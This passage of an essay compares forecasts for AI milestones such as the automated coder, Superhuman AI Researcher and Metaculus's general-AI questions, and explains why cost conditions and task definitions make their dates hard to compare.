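The two coding milestones allow a better comparison than most, because the same group forecast both with the same model. With Lifland's December 2025 assumptions, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030, and its forecast for the superhuman coder was around 2032. The forecast date for the stricter milestone was therefore one to two years later, close to the corrected estimate of 9 to 22 months. The two results aren't independent, since Lifland worked on both. The superhuman coder also has to match a company's best engineers, so part of the difference may come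 from the higher quality requirement.

The automated coder forecasts have moved by a similar amount in a few months. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in time horizons and how useful coding agents had become. In August, the project reported slightly shorter timelines and began using two more methods.

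The August update favours a method based on coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. In its simplest form, the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and would have to reach 20, with a doubling time of five months. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The formula doesn't include a price, so cost affects the result only through the level of uplift that the forecaster thinks corresponds to an automated coder.

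### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously been the most bullish of them, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

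This milestone also has a cost condition. In the December 2025 model, the AI can use 1% of the company's computation for choosing and interpreting experiments, and must also qualify as an automated coder within the 5% limit. If those definitions still apply, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 implies an automated coder by 2027, well before the April medians.

The change followed a METR report that estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, largely because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't judge how convincing it is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*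 (2026), argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than these forecasts imply.

These disagreements about how capable AI is and how quickly it is improving affect the date much more than the cost condition does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's original model, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Even the corrected cost-and-speed gap is small compared with that possible 21-year shift.

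### Enough computation to run the copies

Davidson (2023) handles running costs differently in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

In his model, automating a task requires enough computation to train an AI that can do it, and then enough to run the copies that would do the work. Suppose a million people do a certain task, and an AI needs one chip to replace each of them. If only 200,000 chips are available, AI can do only a fifth of the work, even though it is capable of doing all of it. Automating the rest requires more chips or an AI that needs less computation.

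This cost condition doesn't include a wage, and under the model's default settings it should hardly delay full automation. Training the AI takes about 10 trillion times as much computation as running one copy for a working year, so the computation used for training could run more than a thousand copies for every person on Earth for a working year. The running requirement would matter far more for a system that searched through thousands of possible answers, as o3-preview apparently did.

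Davidson's main result is therefore mostly about ability. According to Open Philanthropy, which published the report, his best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as 20% automation. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. The model's median estimate of the time between the two was three years. The AI Futures Project reports that the model's original forecast for AGI was 2040, but that newer data bring it forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

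### Milestones that leave price out

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two long-running questions about general AI. Neither limits what the system may cost to run.

To count as "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. It also has to beat most students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams. Finally, it has to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. These limits on training and play require learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, but they don't limit cost.

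The "first general AI system" must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on large sets of exam questions and programming problems. In July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker milestone and October 2032 for the stronger one. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, Metaculus's AGI median was February 2033 in early September.

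Other milestones include a cost limit only in their full definitions. The AI Futures Project describes "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no limit on cost. The full definition requires an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, and do any 10% of them at once with half of the country's AI computation. If that half cost $200 billion a year and 10% of remote jobs came to four million, the AI could cost up to $50,000 per job a year.

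### Why the dates can't be subtracted

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Cost condition | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All coding at an AI company | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast, on 5% of computation | Around 2032 (made in December 2025) |
| Automated coder | Replace the coding staff | 5% of computation | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 (April 2026) |
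| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace all AI researchers | 1% of computation for research decisions, 5% for coding | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% of US remote jobs on half of US AI computation | Kokotajlo November 2028 (August 2026) |
| Davidson's full automation | All cognitive tasks | Enough computation to run the copies | 2040 (original forecast) |
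| Weakly general AI | Four tests | None | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| First general AI system | Four harder tests, one with a robot | None | February 2033 (September 2026) |

(Kokotajlo's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes from another reader's comment on the August update.)

Subtracting one forecast date from another can give absurd results. Kokotajlo expected Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which has a limit on computation, more than four years before Metaculus expected a general AI with no such limit. If the cost condition explained this gap, adding it would make AI arrive sooner, which is impossible, so the gap must have another cause.

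One explanation is that the tasks differ. Metaculus's stronger question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while Top-Expert-Dominating AI only has to do cognitive work. Neither of the two Metaculus questions includes a price, but their forecasts were still about four years apart in July, which shows how much the choice of tasks can matter.

Forecasts also differ for reasons other than the definition. In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the automated coder were two years apart, although they used the same definition and much the same model. Forecasters may also make different assumptions about what could slow AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, while someone answering on Metaculus has to allow for a pause, a new law or a war that could delay the milestone.

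### When a cost condition matters most

A cost condition adds the longest delay when AI is far more expensive than people when it first becomes able to do the work, and its price then falls slowly. By the delay formula used for o3, a 30-fold price gap would close in about ten months if prices fell 50-fold a year, a year and a half if they fell tenfold, and more than six years if they fell 1.7-fold, the rate Zhu found across the market. Because these times vary so widely, anyone who includes a price in a milestone also needs to state the expected starting price and rate of decline.

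The price condition adds little or no delay if AI is already cheaper than people when it first masters the work, as the agents in METR's tests were. It also adds little if the budget is very generous, as in Davidson's default settings. If AI is speeding up its own development by then, efficiency should improve faster too, and a delay that would last a year at today's pace might last only a few months.

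How much the delay matters also depends on when the forecaster expects the AI to arrive. An extra nine months is a large part of the time remaining for someone who expects automated research in 2027, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties for someone who expects it in the 2040s.
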